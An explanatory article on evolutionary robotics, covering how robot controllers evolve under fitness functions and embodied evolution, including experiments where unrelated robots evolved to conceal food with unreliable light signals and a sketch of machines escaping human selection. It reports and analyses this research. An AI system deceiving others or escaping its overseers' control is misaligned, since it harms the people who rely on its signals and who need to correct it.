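# Can robots evolve new goals? Evolved and emergent behaviour in populations of machines

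## What would it mean for a machine's behaviour, or its goals, to evolve?

Machines can evolve in a fairly literal sense. Since the early 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics have tested populations of robot control programs, kept the ones that do best, copied those with small random changes, and repeated the process. This has produced robots that navigate, chase, evade and cooperate in ways that nobody programmed. It is harder to say whether the same process could also give machines new goals, and whether it could run without people choosing which programs to copy.

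Engineers hope that evolution will produce designs they would not have thought of. In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, Floreano and Keller (2010) note that evolution can search a larger and less constrained range of solutions than conventional engineering does. Biologists want a second example of evolution to study. In *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, Winfield (2024) recalls the biologist John Maynard Smith's remark in 1992 that science had only one evolving system to look at, and that anyone who wanted general laws would have to turn to artificial ones. There is also a worry that, if selection acts on machines, people might build them for one purpose and find them serving another. Natural selection produced animals that hunt, hide and defend their young, although nobody set them those aims.

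That a machine's behaviour evolved, that its goal evolved, and that the process escaped human selection are separate claims, and one can be true without the others. A walking robot whose gait improves over fifty rounds of testing has evolved new behaviour, but it still walks where its makers want, and they still decide which versions to copy. A computer worm that spreads because virus scanners miss its miscopied versions would have escaped human selection, even if it had no goal. The robot is in a breeder setting, where people decide which machines to copy, while the worm is in an open setting, where copying depends only on what spreads in the environment.

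In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that usefulness to people acts on machines as natural selection acts on plants and animals, and that machines would one day hold supremacy, though for the time being they needed people in order to reproduce. In about 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall sketched a machine that could reproduce without people. It would make others like itself with slight accidental differences, and those best at finding fuel would stay active longest. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of such ideas in the nineteenth century, quotes the sketch. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked on the theory of automata that build copies of themselves; *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists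 a lecture of December 1949 with "evolution" in its title. Nils Aall Barricelli then ran experiments on evolution inside computers, which Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015) describe as pioneering in *Digital Genesis*. Floreano and Keller credit Alan Turing with first proposing, in the 1950s, that selection could generate control systems. He thought intelligent machines were too difficult for people to design and suggested using mutation and selective reproduction instead. Experiments on autonomous robots did not begin until the early 1990s.

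### The conditions for natural selection

Biologists usually summarise Darwin's theory as three conditions. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation). Offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population (inheritance). The differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves (fitness differences). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* traces the best-known statement of them to the biologist Richard Lewontin in 1970, and collects the counterexamples that philosophers have since found to it.

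Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, offers a repaired version that defines evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to variation among its members, where the variation causes them to reproduce at different rates and is inherited by their offspring.

Selection favours a trait only if the trait causes its bearers to leave more copies. Suppose robots with red casings leave more copies than robots with blue ones, but only because a fire destroyed the shed where the blue ones stood. Red has then spread by accident. If the red robots instead left more copies because they happened to have better steering, selection favoured the steering, and red spread only because the same robots had both traits. The fact that a trait has become common is therefore weak evidence that selection favoured it.

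The other is "rates". Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that both split into two offspring, one type after a day and the other after two days. Each individual leaves the same number of offspring, but the faster type doubles every day while the slower one multiplies by only about 1.41 (the square root of 2), so the faster type takes over. For software, which can copy itself in seconds, how fast a program copies itself may matter more than anything else about it.

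These conditions don't require genes, cells or life, and they don't exclude a breeder. Godfrey-Smith says that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. That seems right, because a person who scores the variants is part of the environment that makes some of them multiply. The distinction matters a great deal for control, however, because a breeder can decide to stop selecting.

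Selection can also be at work in a population whose mix of types isn't changing, including a population of machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if each of two types spreads whenever it is the rarer one, the population settles at a stable mixture.

### How an evolutionary algorithm meets them

An evolutionary algorithm is designed to create these conditions. Several of the Lausanne experiments that Floreano and Keller review used a small wheeled robot with eight distance sensors and two motors. Its controller is a neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections of differing strength. If every sensor connects to both motors, there are sixteen connections, and sixteen numbers determine how the robot responds to what it senses. If the number for the connection from a left-hand sensor to the right-hand motor is strongly negative, a nearby wall on the left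 slows the right wheel, and the robot turns away. The robot's genome is the list of these sixteen numbers.

The run begins with, say, 80 genomes full of random numbers. Most of the robots they control spin on the spot or drive into walls, but they do so differently, which provides the variation. Each robot drives around for a fixed time while a computer works out its score. People wrote the formula for this score, called the fitness function, beforehand; here it might reward speed and penalise collisions. The algorithm throws away the genomes with low scores and copies those with high ones, which creates the difference in copying success. Copying also provides inheritance, because a robot with almost the same sixteen numbers as its parent drives in almost the same way. During copying, the algorithm deliberately swaps stretches between pairs of genomes and alters a few numbers at random, so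 that there is something new to test in the next generation.

The sixteen numbers in the genome set the strengths of the network's connections. The robot's behaviour results from the network, the body and the room acting together. Even in a robot that performs well, no part of the genome refers to walls or contains a rule to avoid collisions.

People may be involved in every step of a machine's evolution. Winfield describes a study in which the biologist John Long and his team evolved the tails of swimming robots to test an idea about early fish. Each genome consisted of two numbers, and a population of three robots evolved over ten generations. Between generations, the team made the new tails by hand from gelatine. This is evolution by the definition above, even though the process stayed firmly under the team's control.

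How fast does selection work? Suppose a variant makes up 1% of a large population and leaves 5% more copies per generation than its only rival. If p is the variant's share now, its share in the next generation is

p′ = 1.05p / (1.05p + (1 − p)).

The ratio of variant to rival is simpler to follow than the variant's share. It starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. The variant passes half the population when 1.05ⁿ exceeds 99, which happens when n exceeds ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94.2, so it is in the majority after 95 generations. Its share rises from 1% to only 1.05% in the first generation and takes about 50 generations to reach 10%. Around the midpoint it gains more than a percentage point every generation, and by generation 140 it has passed 90%. Someone who checked the population now and then might see no change for a long time and then a rapid takeover. The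 95 generations take about eight years if each lasts a month, or about sixteen hours if each lasts ten minutes.

The calculation assumes a large population and a constant advantage. In a population of 100 robots, 1% is a single robot, and one unlucky trial could remove it permanently.

Not all change in a population comes from selection, and the Price equation, which Godfrey-Smith discusses, separates the sources. Let z be some measurable trait, such as driving speed, let w be the number of copies a machine leaves relative to the average, and let Δz be the difference between a machine's copies and the machine itself. Then

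change in average z = Cov(w, z) + Cov(w, Δz) + E(Δz).

The first term measures whether machines with more of the trait leave more copies (Cov stands for covariance, the tendency of two quantities to rise together). The last term is the average difference between originals and copies, regardless of how many copies each machine leaves, and the middle term mixes the two effects. In the example above, only the first term contributes. But if a company updates the software of every robot overnight, the whole change falls under the last term because selection played no part in it.

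### Can selection act without reproduction?

In *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) argue, against the usual view, that natural selection can work without reproduction. If so, it could act on robots, which are mostly built in factories and have no parents. They simulated two kinds of unit, A and B, neither of which could reproduce. The environment generated both at random, at first producing B at twice the rate of A. Each A changed the environment in a way that made further A's more likely, and the change outlasted the unit that made it. At regular intervals the program removed every unit, so that only the changes to the environment carried over. With unlimited resources, and with B unable to change anything, A's made up 83% of the population after two removals.

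In this account, memory takes the place of inheritance. Papale and colleagues use the term for anything that keeps the mix of types in a population fairly stable over time. Among machines, for example, a popular robot might leave behind charging points, spare parts and trained mechanics. These would make it cheaper to build more of the same model, so the model would spread even though no robot had copied anything.

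Whether to call this evolution is partly a matter of definition. Godfrey-Smith's summary excludes it by requiring different rates of reproduction, though he admits a grey area around change through survival alone and advises against drawing the border too sharply. The more serious limit is that the simulation has no mutations. It shows one existing type displacing another, but a new goal would have to come from new variation.

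### Emergence and evolution

A group of machines can surprise its makers without evolving. In flocking, the standard example, each simulated bird follows three fixed rules: keep a little distance from its neighbours, match their direction, and stay close to the group. The birds then move as one flock, splitting around obstacles and joining up again. This behaviour is called emergent because it arises from the interaction among the birds, and none of the rules describes a flock. It is not evolution, because the birds don't copy themselves and their rules don't change during the run.

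When behaviour evolves, the rules that produce it change. In one of the Lausanne experiments, robots came to drive with their better-equipped side in front, although the score did not depend on direction, because those that drove the other way hit more corners and left fewer copies of their controllers. By the end, selection had changed the robots' controllers.

Restarting a system from its original code shows whether its behaviour is emergent or evolved. The flock forms again within seconds, but the robots go back to moving clumsily and need generations of selection to recover what they lost. Emergence and evolution can also combine, since selection can favour individual rules because of the group pattern they produce.

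### Three things called a "goal"

The word "goal" causes more confusion than "evolve" because people use it to mean at least three different things. Suppose a cleaning robot evolves over generations and also learns during its working life.

A cleaning robot's fitness function is the score its makers use to decide which genomes to copy, such as the area of clean floor after an hour. It is stored on the makers' computer, and the robot may contain no trace of it. The robot's reward function is an internal signal that marks which outcomes to repeat, perhaps a pulse for every gram of dust that enters the bag. Its pursued goal is the outcome it actually steers towards as circumstances change. That goal might be finding dust, but if the dust in the test rooms always lay under furniture, it might equally be finding dark places. Nobody could tell which while the robot stayed in those rooms.

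A robot need not have all three. Floreano and Keller chose experiments in which the network stays fixed during a robot's life, so the robot does not learn and has no reward function. That leaves only a score applied from outside and some behaviour to interpret. The definition of a goal used here requires only steering that a test can detect, though some critics deny that a machine can have goals at all.

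Each sense needs a different kind of evidence. In a breeder setting, the fitness function is a few lines of code outside the population, so mutation cannot change it, and an investigator can check whether it changed by looking at the record of who edited the code. An open setting has no written fitness function, so the investigator has to work out what makes machines multiply by comparing those that leave many copies with those that leave few, and then altering the suspected trait to see whether the copying rate changes.

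A reward function can evolve if the genome encodes it. Researchers can then directly compare the ancestor's reward function with the descendant's. A difference in the code may not affect behaviour, so the better test is to give the descendant the ancestor's reward function, let it learn from scratch, and see whether the old behaviour returns.

Pursued goals are the hardest to establish, because in general nobody can read them off the code. An experimenter can test for them by separating outcomes that used to coincide, for example by putting the dust in the middle of a bright floor, leaving the dark corners clean, and watching where the robot goes, then running its ancestor through the same room. Failure in the new room proves little, because evolved robots often rely on quirks of the place where they evolved, as Floreano and Keller warn, and perform worse where those quirks are missing. A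 robot that bumps about in the new room has lost a skill, but one that crosses the dusty floor without a collision, parks in a clean dark corner, and finds another dark corner when someone switches on a lamp has a different goal from the one its makers intended.

Showing that robots have a new goal, such as seeking the dark, would not show that the goal evolved. A robot may have learned it. To check, the experimenter can build a new robot from the same genome, with no memories, and test it before it has learned anything. The goal may also have spread by luck. To test for this, the experimenter needs a second population with the same mutation rate, in which the genomes to copy are chosen at random. If robots that seek the dark become just as common there, selection does not explain them.

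## What do robots evolve to do when people set the score?

A fitness function defines success but not how a robot should achieve it, so the people who write one cannot foresee all the behaviour it will reward. In experiments in Lausanne, engineers and biologists scored robots on how long they stayed near food, and gave each robot a blue light whose use did not directly affect their scores. In some populations, the robots evolved to use the light to guide one another to the food. In others, the robots lit up in the wrong places and fed less than robots whose lights the researchers had disabled.

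### Food, poison and a blue light

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put colonies of ten robots into an arena three metres square, with food and poison near opposite corners. Both gave off the same red light, which was visible from anywhere in the arena. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each one, which was grey for food and black for poison. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison. Each colony went through ten one-minute trials. Only eight robots could fit around the food at once, and they sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that showed the others where the food was risked losing its place.

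The controller was a very simple neural network, with ten inputs each connected directly to three outputs. Eight inputs measured the red and the blue light in each quarter of the robot's view. The other two registered contact with food or poison, and their signals faded over the next few seconds. Two outputs drove the tracks, and the third turned on the blue light whenever it rose above zero. The genome was a string of 240 binary digits that set the strengths of the 30 connections. Each digit had a 1% chance of flipping when the algorithm copied it, an average of 2.4 flips per genome.

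Each population consisted of 1,000 robots in 100 colonies, and in each generation the algorithm chose 200 robots as parents. The researchers varied how they grouped the robots and how the algorithm chose parents. In some populations, each colony consisted of ten clones. In others, the robots were grouped at random. Relatedness, written r, measures how much more alike two members of a group are in their genomes than two robots drawn at random from the population. It is 1 among clones and 0 in the random colonies. The algorithm chose either the 200 robots with the best individual scores or every robot from the 20 colonies with the best average scores. For each of the four combinations, the researchers evolved 20 populations for 500 generations, starting from random genomes, and another 20 with the blue lights disabled.

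The robots evolved in a simulation that modelled their physics. Evolving a single population with real robots in one arena would have taken almost a year, and evolving the 80 populations with working lights would have taken about 76 years. The researchers then loaded evolved genomes into real robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had.

| Members of a colony | Robots that became parents | Where the lights came on | Feeding, compared with disabled lights |
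|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | All those in the best colonies | At the food (12 populations) or at the poison (8) | Better |
| Clones | The best individuals | At the food or, less often, at the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | All those in the best colonies | At the food or, less often, at the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | The best individuals | Away from the food | Worse |

Clones selected by colony evolved two opposite signalling codes under the same score. In 12 populations, robots lit up at the food and drove towards blue light. In the other eight, they lit up at the poison, and in seven of those they drove away from blue light. Lighting up at the food worked better, with a mean performance of 259.6 against 197.0. Floreano and colleagues suggest this is because a feeding robot can keep signalling for as long as it feeds, and because other robots can see the blue light even when the crowd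 blocks the red light.

None of the eight populations switched to the better code, lighting up at food instead of poison, in the last 200 generations. In a colony that avoided blue light, a mutant that lit up at food would have driven its own clones away from it. Changing the response without changing the signal would have been just as bad. Switching was possible only where the old code was weak. Clones selected by colony lit up 82.3% of the time when they detected poison. Clones selected individually did so only 18.3% of the time, and three of their populations switched.

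Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, found another case in which the worse code evolved. In their simulation, a sender could detect which of five sites held food, and a receiver had to learn the site from the sender in a nest. The sender could vary the strength of a signal, but receivers came to rely on when the sender returned or how long it stayed. When the researchers fixed the sender's movements so that timing carried no information, signal strength became the code, and receivers spent 51% of the scored time at the food instead of 47%. The timing code evolved because populations that could use timing evolved communication 42 times faster. A sender returns sooner from a nearby site even if no receiver is paying attention, so timing carried information before any signal had evolved.

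### How a misleading light evolved

In all 20 populations of unrelated robots selected individually, robots tended to turn on their lights far from the food. In 17 of those populations, other robots still drove towards the light at the end, although one would expect them to have evolved to avoid it or at least ignore it.

This behaviour probably evolved from an accident. In the first generation, the lights flash at random and no robot can find the food. Selection soon favours robots that reach the food and stay there. Their lights still flash at random, but as more robots gather at the food, there is more blue light around it than elsewhere. A mutant that steers towards blue light now finds food faster than its rivals and leaves more copies, so the attraction spreads. Once most robots head for blue light, a robot that lights up while feeding attracts competitors that may push it off the food,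 so staying dark while feeding spreads as well.

Floreano and colleagues offered this only as a possible explanation, but they tested its first step. When they made the lights flash at random throughout, the robots evolved to approach blue light, which is consistent with the explanation. The attraction also weakened over the last 200 generations of the main experiment, which makes sense if the light was becoming a poor guide.

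Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed the process generation by generation, again in simulation and with unrelated robots selected individually. They measured how much the blue light revealed about the direction of the food. At each moment before a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its view from most blue to least and noted which one the food was in. If p₁ is the share of the time that the food lay in the bluest quarter, p₂ the share for the next bluest, and so on, then the information is

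I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄).

When the light is useless, the food is equally often in every quarter, so H is ln 4 and I is 0. When the food is always in the bluest quarter, H is 0 and I is 1.

The information peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. It would be 0.12 if, for example, the food lay in the bluest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the other quarters 16% of the time. This was a weak clue, but it was enough to make following the light worthwhile. The robots then began to light up less, especially near the food, and the information fell until about generation 46. After generation 52, they were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

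The information in the light never reached zero, however, and the robots were still slightly attracted to blue light in generation 500. Mitri and colleagues explain that selection against lighting up at the food weakened as the light became less informative, because the other robots evolved to follow it less. For example, a robot that lights up at the food might lose a tenth of its feeding time when the others follow blue light closely, but only a hundredth when they follow it less. Mutation meanwhile keeps producing such robots at the same rate, so the population settles where selection removes them only as fast as mutation produces them.

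The evidence for this explanation is good but not overwhelming. As it predicts, selection against lighting up at the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to the light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. The researchers also cut the mutation rate a hundredfold from generation 250 onwards. Lighting up near the food fell by a third, as expected, but the robots' light still revealed about as much about where the food was. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots foraged better, so more of them crowded round the food, which made up for each one flashing less often.

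Weak selection also allowed the robots' behaviour to vary. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. Statements about what "the robots" evolved to do therefore describe an average.

### Hamilton's rule

Why should clones signal honestly when unrelated robots don't? The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the general answer in 1964. Selection favours helping when

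rb − c > 0,

where c is what the helper loses, b is what the recipient gains, both in terms of reproduction, and r is their relatedness. A genome that makes its bearer help loses copies through the helper but gains them through any recipient that carries the same genome.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, built a simulation that let them set all three quantities in Hamilton's rule. Eight small robots pushed food items to a white wall. One output of each robot's network determined whether it kept or shared the reward. A robot that kept the reward received c points. If it shared the reward, it received nothing and the other seven split b points equally.

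In a group with three copies of one genome, three of a second and two of a third, a robot shares its genome with a quarter of its companions on average, so r is about 0.25. If an item is worth 1 point to a robot that keeps it and a total of 6 points to the others if it shares, then on average 1.5 of those 6 points go to copies of its own genome. That gives rb − c = 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 0.5, so sharing should spread. If the others received only 3 points, rb − c would be 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25, and keeping should spread instead. Among unrelated robots rb is zero, so selection should never favour sharing, however much the others gain.

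The researchers combined five levels of relatedness (r) with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b) and evolved 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations, over 500 generations. In every case, sharing became common when r exceeded c/b and rare when r was lower. When the two were equal, selection favoured neither more sharing nor less. The average level of sharing then stayed near its starting value of one half, while separate populations drifted to very different levels. The usual derivation of the rule assumes that each mutation changes success only slightly. The rule held here even though, in two of the combinations, more than 40% of test mutations changed a robot's performance by over a quarter.

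This is an unusually clean test, because costs and benefits are very hard to measure in wild animals. That is partly because Waibel and colleagues designed the rewards to simply add up, whereas in nature the value of help often depends on how many others are helping. They also built the choice between keeping and sharing into the network, so evolution set how often the robots shared but did not create the option.

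In an experiment that Floreano and Keller review, the robots had no such output. Robots in groups of ten could push small or large tokens. One robot could move a small token, which scored a point for that robot alone. A large token took at least two robots to move and scored a point for all ten. Unrelated robots specialised in small tokens, while clones mostly pushed the large ones, although this reduced their individual scores.

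In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller studied the blue-light signal again, using five levels of relatedness and 30 populations at each. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably the light indicated food and the better they fed. To check that signalling was responsible, the researchers repeated the experiment with robots that could not see blue light, and the link between relatedness and feeding disappeared. *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* reports a similar pattern in a selection experiment with bacteria, in which chemical signalling declined as relatedness fell.

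Hamilton's rule in this simple form doesn't explain why unrelated robots signalled helpfully when the algorithm selected whole colonies. Every robot in a winning colony became a parent, so giving up its place at the food didn't reduce a robot's chance of becoming one, as long as the colony's average score rose.

Unrelated robots that meet repeatedly might also help one another by trading favours. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated pairs of robots that collected food and occasionally got stuck. A stuck robot got free five times faster if its partner came and waited beside it, which left the partner less time to feed. Robots paired with clones evolved to help, and unrelated ones evolved to keep away. The researchers then added an input that recorded how often the partner had helped. None of the ten populations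 evolved to use this input to reward helpful partners within 2,000 generations.

The network was capable of reciprocity, and the original score did not rule it out. When André and Nolfi changed the score to reward robots for helping only helpful partners, reciprocators evolved within 1,500 generations. They then restored the original score and added about one reciprocator per generation to ordinary populations, and reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs. Reciprocity had not evolved on its own because a selfish robot needed at least 15 mutations to become an efficient reciprocator, and robots with only some of those mutations did badly. Some stayed so close to their partners that they neglected to feed. A behaviour can therefore be compatible with a score and still be very unlikely to evolve under it.

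### Predators and prey

When two populations compete, each one changes what works for the other. Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, evolved 100 predators against 100 prey for 100 generations. The predator had a camera. The prey could drive twice as fast, but it detected objects only within three or four centimetres and had blind spots towards the rear. If the predator touched the prey within the time limit, the predator scored 1 and the prey 0; otherwise the scores were reversed.

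Biologists have suggested that such contests can become arms races, in which each side drives the other to greater sophistication. Here they mostly went round in circles:

- Predators that chased caught prey that sat still by a wall.
- Prey then evolved to drive fast and outran the chasers.
- Predators evolved to wait and strike when a fast prey came close.
- Prey evolved to sit still again, which was safe from a predator that waited, and chasing came back.

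In the best run, fast driving appeared among the prey in generation 21, disappeared 15 generations later, and returned in generations 58 and 98. To test whether the robots were improving overall, the researchers matched the best robot of each generation against the best opponents from every generation. On average over ten runs, later robots did no better than earlier ones. They had adapted to their current opponents and lost what had worked against previous ones.

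Cycling diminished when the researchers drew opponents from all previous generations, because a robot then had to cope with old strategies as well as new ones. It also diminished when they gave the prey a camera, which let it refine an escape strategy instead of abandoning it. With the camera, both populations improved over the generations even when they faced only recent opponents.

Most of this happened in simulation, but some happened on real machines. Floreano and Keller describe ten simulated runs of 100 generations and three runs of 25 generations with real robots, in which the score depended on how long the prey survived. Strategies cycled in both settings. In one simulated run, the predators became so good at catching prey that they lost the ability to avoid walls, because they almost always caught the prey before they would have hit one. Later they evolved to back against a wall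 and wait. The prey's infrared sensors detected the predator's body less well than the white walls, so the prey noticed it too late. Nolfi and Floreano add that some simulated strategies never appeared on the real robots, where sensor noise eliminated those that depended on precise conditions.

The rule that predators score for catching and prey for escaping stayed the same, but the behaviour that earned points under it changed. A population can therefore face changing demands under a fixed fitness function, so continual change in behaviour is not evidence that the function has changed.

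### Is it deception?

The Lausanne researchers changed their vocabulary over time. In 2007, Floreano and colleagues called light emitted away from the food a "deceptive" signal. In the 2009 paper they wrote of suppressing information, and in the later paper on relatedness they called the signals "unreliable". Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* kept the stronger word, "deceive", for the 2009 experiment.

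Biologists call a signal deceptive, whether or not the sender intends anything, if it evolved because it makes receivers respond in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receivers. Even by this definition, the case for deception in the robots is weaker than the word suggests. The 2009 results clearly show that selection favoured going dark at the food, which is concealment. The stronger claim that robots lure rivals elsewhere requires that a robot gain something by lighting up away from the food. One could test this by disabling a single evolved robot's light everywhere except at the food and seeing whether it feeds less. If it feeds just as well, the light it showed elsewhere is a leftover that was under little selection pressure to disappear.

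In everyday speech, a deceiver also intends to mislead someone, and nothing in these robots could amount to such an intention. The network has no input for whether another robot has followed its light, and no memory beyond the fading trace of food or poison. If every other robot were blind to blue light, an evolved robot would still switch its light on and off according to the same 30 numbers. Misleading others was therefore not one of its pursued goals. "Unreliable signalling" is a safer description, and "concealment" is fair for what happened near the food.

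The fitness function was not part of the robots' genomes, and it stayed the same throughout. Unrelated robots that kept their lights off at the food scored well because the function didn't count how much their neighbours ate. Under the same function, robots evolved helpful signals when the colonies consisted of clones or when the researchers selected whole colonies. The researchers could therefore influence whether robots evolved to inform or mislead one another by choosing which robots to group together and which to copy, without changing the fitness function.

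## What do robots evolve to do when nobody sets a score?

In the Lausanne experiments, a computer compared the robots' scores and selected which genomes to copy. Embodied evolution needs no such computer, because the robots pass genomes to one another and replace their own while they operate. Some versions also have no fitness function, so a genome spreads only if the robots carrying it keep running and meeting others. Under these conditions, robots have evolved to avoid walls, find food, signal their positions, and gather around an object that was of no use to them.

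Watson, Ficici and Pollack coined the term "embodied evolution" in 1999, in work with real robots. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto review what followed in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2018). For about ten years, researchers mostly used fewer than ten robots, to test several genomes at once. Since 2010 they have also simulated swarms of 100 or more and studied how the group behaves. The approach is attractive in practice because robots could adapt to places nobody could model beforehand. Their controllers also evolve in the bodies and surroundings they have to work in, so they don't lose performance in a move from simulation to reality.

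### One robot's control loop

Each robot runs on one active genome and keeps a store of others that it has received. In their review, Bredeche and colleagues describe a loop that every robot runs for itself:

1. The robot senses its surroundings and acts, as its active genome dictates.
2. If the designers have given it a task, it measures its own performance.
3. If another robot is nearby, it sends that robot its genome, receives one in return, and stores it.
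4. When its time or its virtual energy runs out, it selects one or more genomes from the store, mutates or mixes them, and lets the result take control in place of the old genome.

The robot's body doesn't change in the last step. Only genomes reproduce, and each robot hosts a succession of them. The robots don't wait for one another, so there may be no clear generations. Some designs replace genomes sooner. In Watson, Ficici and Pollack's version, a robot could replace its genome when it received a promising one.

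The loop still works if designers leave out the second step. The robot then has no information about which of its stored genomes is best and may pick one at random.

### Why selection remains

*Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents* (Bredeche and Montanier, 2010) introduced an algorithm called mEDEA that works this way, and other researchers have since used it as a baseline. Each robot constantly broadcasts its genome over a short range. At the end of a fixed lifetime, it deletes that genome, however well it has done, and picks one at random from those it has received. It mutates the new genome slightly and starts again. A robot that has received no genomes stops and waits for another robot to pass by.

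Although each robot picks at random, some genomes are in more stores than others. Suppose that 50 of 100 robots roam and the other 50 stay near their starting points. A roaming robot passes its genome to six others in a lifetime, and one that stays put passes its genome to two. Together the roaming robots deliver 300 copies and the others 100, so three-quarters of all stored genomes produce roaming. If the robots mix freely, about 75 of them will roam in the next generation. In general, if p is the share of robots that roam, their share in the next generation is

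p′ = 6p / (6p + 2(1 − p)).

Starting from 50%, the roaming share rises to 75%, 90% and then 96% over three generations. The ratio of roaming to staying triples every generation, so a roaming variant that starts at 1% of a large population becomes the majority after five generations, compared with 95 for the variant with a 5% advantage in the earlier example.

Roaming also uses energy. If roaming robots run out of energy a quarter of the way through their lives, each delivers only about 1.5 copies, while a robot that stays put delivers two, so roaming declines. The same algorithm can therefore lead to either behaviour spreading, depending on how much energy the arena provides.

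Selection disappears if every robot meets every other one, because the same number of robots then store each genome. The mix of genomes changes only by chance.

### Experiments with mEDEA

In *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues simulated 100 robots for 150 generations. For the first 75, energy didn't matter, and a genome only had to reach other robots. The researchers then abruptly introduced an energy limit. A robot used 400 units in a full lifetime and gained 100 from each food item, so it needed four items to break even. Food grew back within one lifetime if no more than half the robots were active, but took ten lifetimes if all of them were.

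In the first phase, the robots evolved to avoid obstacles but explored little. After the energy limit took effect, the number of active robots fell, then recovered as copies of the few successful genomes spread. Robots now travelled further and, in some circumstances, drove towards food. On average they collected about as much energy as they used. This did not surprise Bredeche and colleagues, since collecting more would leave less time for meeting other robots. Three of the 100 runs ended in extinction. More runs would probably have ended this way if the simulation had not refilled robots that ran out of energy, which allowed them to receive a new genome.

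Without a score, it is hard to tell whether later genomes are better than earlier ones or have just been lucky. The researchers tested this by making genomes from different generations compete. In each contest, they drew one genome from each of ten generations, put each into ten robots, turned off mutation, and counted the copies of each genome after 100 generations. Over more than 1,000 contests, later genomes generally did better than early ones. The predators and prey in Lausanne, by contrast, had a score but showed no overall improvement in most conditions.

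### The useless sun

In another set of simulations, the researchers put an object called the sun at one end of an empty arena. It gave no energy, but each robot could sense its distance and direction. Every 50 generations, the sun moved to the opposite end. The researchers ran 213 combinations of population size and radio range, 24 times each, and classified one run from each combination by hand. The robots gathered at the sun in 59% of these runs and at the opposite end in 8%. They died out in 20%, and the rest were mixed or unclear. In populations of 50 or more, 85% of runs ended with all the robots heading for the sun.

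The sun was useful only as a meeting place. Once some robots headed for it, others that did the same met more robots and passed on more copies. The researchers had supplied the sensors and expected some robots to use the sun this way, but they had not programmed the robots to seek it or set a score that rewarded doing so.

They then tried the algorithm on up to 20 real robots, each about seven centimetres across, in an arena of 2.8 by 2.3 metres at the Bristol Robotics Lab. A lifetime lasted about 70 seconds and a run lasted 30 to 45 minutes, depending on the batteries. In the run they describe in most detail, with 19 robots, some began to gather at the sun within the first few minutes. After 400 seconds this behaviour collapsed, possibly because too few robots had adopted it, and the number of active robots fell to eight. The behaviour then returned more strongly, until all 19 were active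 and most were near the sun.

At 1,400 seconds, an experimenter moved the sun to the other end. The number of active robots fell to 14 and recovered to 18 as the robots slowly converged on the new position. The connection strengths that linked the sun's direction to the robots' steering stayed in the same range, which suggests the robots didn't need to evolve a new response. Reaching the sun was therefore a goal the robots pursued, though a very simple one, since the controller had no hidden layer and a few connections were enough to produce the steering.

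The researchers did a lot to help the robots evolve. All 20 robots could meet one another in the small arena, which would have removed selection, so the researchers limited each robot's store to the first 17 genomes it received. They gave a new random genome to any robot that had been inactive for five generations. Short-range radio was not available, so they imitated it with Wi-Fi and a camera system that tracked every robot. As in an open setting, nobody chose which genomes to copy, but people controlled the arena and decided how long robots lived, how far they could transmit, and when to stop the experiment.

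### Restraint when energy is scarce

In an arena where food grows back slowly, a robot that takes more than it needs leaves less for the others, and if they all do this, all the robots may stop. The threat of extinction doesn't in itself favour restraint, because a genome that makes robots greedy can spread until the food runs out.

In *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons*, Montanier and Bredeche nevertheless found that altruism evolved under mEDEA-style selection in an environment where the population would otherwise die out. Hamilton's rule may explain this, because genomes travel only between robots that come close to one another, so the neighbours most likely to eat the food a robot leaves often carry near-copies of its genome. A later study by the same researchers, *Evolution of Altruism and Spatial Dispersion*, found that altruism was strongly correlated with how widely the robots spread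 out, as biological theory predicts. The researchers add that other interactions in the arena can obscure this relationship.

### Signalling in NoiseWorld

Robots that must meet to reproduce could benefit from telling one another where they are. Grouchy, D'Eleuterio and colleagues (2016), in *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication*, tested whether robots would evolve to do so in NoiseWorld, a simulation with no fitness function. Whenever two robots come close enough, they produce an offspring, and a robot chosen at random dies.

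This is enough to create selection. On an island of 50 robots, each birth gives a robot a 1 in 50 chance of dying, so a robot lasts for 50 births on average. Each birth has two parents, so the average robot becomes a parent twice in its lifetime. Each offspring gets about half its genome from each parent, so two offspring are just enough to replace the robot. Genomes whose carriers reproduce less often than average therefore become rarer. If the other robots reproduce faster, these carriers also have less time to reproduce, because every birth is another chance of dying.

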